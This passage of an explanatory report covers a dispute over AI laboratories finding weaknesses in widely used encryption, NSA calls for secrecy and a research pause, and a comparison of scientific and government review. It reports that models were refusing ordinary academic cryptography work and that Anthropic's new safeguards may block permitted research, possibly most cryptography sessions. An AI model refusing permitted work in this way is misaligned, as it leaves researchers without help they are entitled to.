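Soghoian doubts that the government can contain the knowledge. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, arguing that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did know and kept quiet, organisations lost years when they could have replaced their encryption without rushing.

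The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws that it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. This is reasonable even if the NSA knew nothing about the weaknesses, because it would still be tempted to keep the next one secret.

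Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on research could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He notes that the government designed the Clipper chip and promoted it as safe before Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it. He also cites Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason to distrust the NSA's influence over encryption.

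On 8 December, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs published the angriest objection, *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that limits on AI models would let the NSA suppress independent research, which he thinks it has wanted to do for half a century. Colleagues had told him that models were refusing ordinary academic work that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

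While Grubbs was writing, Anthropic announced new restrictions that forbid customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The restrictions apply even to customers in its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might also block permitted work, including the design of new encryption and some research in number theory. It expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models.

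Even so, the safeguards could interfere with much of cryptography research, because cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves cryptography research (an invented number). If all the affected sessions were among them, the safeguards would interfere with up to 60% of those sessions.

Grubbs also warned that the restrictions could slow the repairs. Engineers need to understand an attack, find the vulnerable systems and design replacements, and AI models could help with all of this. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers will not get. He thinks that in the medium term some American cryptographers may move to European universities, while others will join AI companies and do secret work there.

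The restrictions reach further than the 1981 scheme in one respect, because a company that controls a model can prevent some papers from being written. Under the 1981 scheme, the NSA could ask to see a finished paper but could do little about the tools used to produce it. Researchers can avoid the restrictions by switching to models they run on their own computers, but those are less capable.

### Cryptographers outside the United States

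A clearance requirement would be especially hard on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the research only to American staff.

Excluding these people would also remove much of the relevant expertise. Researchers working in Europe designed much of ML-KEM, one of NIST's lattice standards. Foreign banks and governments that use American standards may be less willing to trust them if only Americans can see the evidence of weaknesses. They would have to take the NSA's word that a replacement was sound, and they have good reason to hesitate because the NSA is widely believed to have put a backdoor in an earlier NIST standard, Dual_EC_DRBG.

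The Cryptography Incident Review Group avoided this problem by including members from several countries. But an international group may be unable to review a result once an American agency has classified it, so the government's choice of reviewer could determine who is allowed to help later.

### Whether rivals abroad will find the same results

Goldwasser, Soghoian and the two companies all argue that others will make the same discoveries. The best evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other. Google had also made unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. If one group succeeds, others working on the same problem with similar tools probably will too.

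But all three are American companies with some of the most capable models in the world, so their success is weaker evidence of what groups with less capable models could do. The laboratories believed they would need a lot of computing power to turn their progress into a break, and rivals with fewer chips might take much longer.

One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If a Chinese laboratory were 90 days behind in cryptography and worked at the same pace, a 60-day pause would reduce Anthropic's lead to 30 days. But the estimates apply to models in general, and nobody outside China knows how much effort its laboratories are putting into encryption.

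Some secret cryptographic discoveries have been rediscovered quickly and others slowly. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised a method very similar to RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later. IBM's cryptographers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics did not publish it until 1990, about 16 years later. AI will probably shorten these gaps, because a laboratory can set many copies of a model to work on one problem.

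The announcements will have shortened them further, because rivals now know that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Before 2 December, a foreign laboratory might have spent its computing power on something else.

Rediscovery matters most if it happens before people have replaced their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish their own replacements by mid-2027, but many organisations will take longer. The NSA also warned that spies may record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption, and its patients' records must stay private for five years after that. To protect the last record sent under the old system, the method of attack would have to stay secret for eight years. Few people on either side of the dispute would expect it to stay secret that long, so withholding the method can only give organisations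 more time to replace their encryption.

Deciding whether to continue the research is harder, because new findings can be stolen. Suppose a hostile state has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness by itself. American laboratories would certainly find it if they kept looking, but the state would have a 20% chance of stealing their result. Continuing the research would raise the state's chance of learning about the weakness from 30% to 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), but defenders would have a warning. Research would then be safer if the warning let them avoid more than about a third of the harm.

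With a 50% chance of theft, the state would get the method 65% of the time, and the warning would have to prevent more than half of the harm. These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. The search should continue if the laboratories are secure and defenders can act quickly, but the NSA has a better case for a pause if spies can easily get in and repairs take many years. The NSA's claim that foreign agents are targeting the companies supports a pause, though the faster repairs it calls for would strengthen the case for continuing.

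### The two reviews compared

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Cryptography Incident Review Group | The NSA and other US agencies |
| Private stage | 16 to 30 November | Since the summer, according to VandeHei |
| What the public received | The mathematics and a reasoned assessment | A warning and advice on what to replace |
| What the reviewer asked of the companies | To share more of their research | To pause research, according to unnamed sources |

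The scientists took two weeks and the government took more than two months, but the scientists had an easier task. They had to judge how much a result mattered, and nobody needed to repair anything before publication. The government had to warn the owners of vulnerable systems without helping attackers. VandeHei reported that the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

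The scientists were also more open, again partly because the method they received could not soon break encryption in daily use. If it could have, they might well have recommended secrecy too. Their openness still helped people act sensibly. A bank's engineers could read why the lattice standards were still safe, but they had to guess which of their older systems worried the NSA. Soghoian observed that the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as hostile, had become the most useful source of technical information, because NIST had said so little and the experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet. Those experts risked losing access to the findings if they spoke.

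Each reviewer had expertise that the other lacked. The group's members include specialists in the mathematics of lattices, and other academics can judge their work. NSA staff can compare a new result with decades of secret research and with intelligence about foreign code-breakers. The NSA may also have an interest in leaving a weakness unfixed, though its public call to abandon the old methods makes that less plausible in this case.

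The group depended on what Anthropic chose to share, and an Anthropic employee announced the group's existence. Otto found that the group's website did not specify how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. A company could consult such a group about a harmless result, take credit for being open, and send a more damaging result elsewhere. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this, but the group could not have prevented it.

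Researchers seem to have accepted the scientists' review more readily than the government's, which drew protests within days. Knodel called for more institutions like the scientists' group, and Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) suggested it could be a model for independent review of other discoveries made by AI. However, no one has surveyed cryptographers, and people who are content with a policy seldom write essays about it. The group has also had an easier time because, as far as outsiders know, it has never asked an author to withhold a result.
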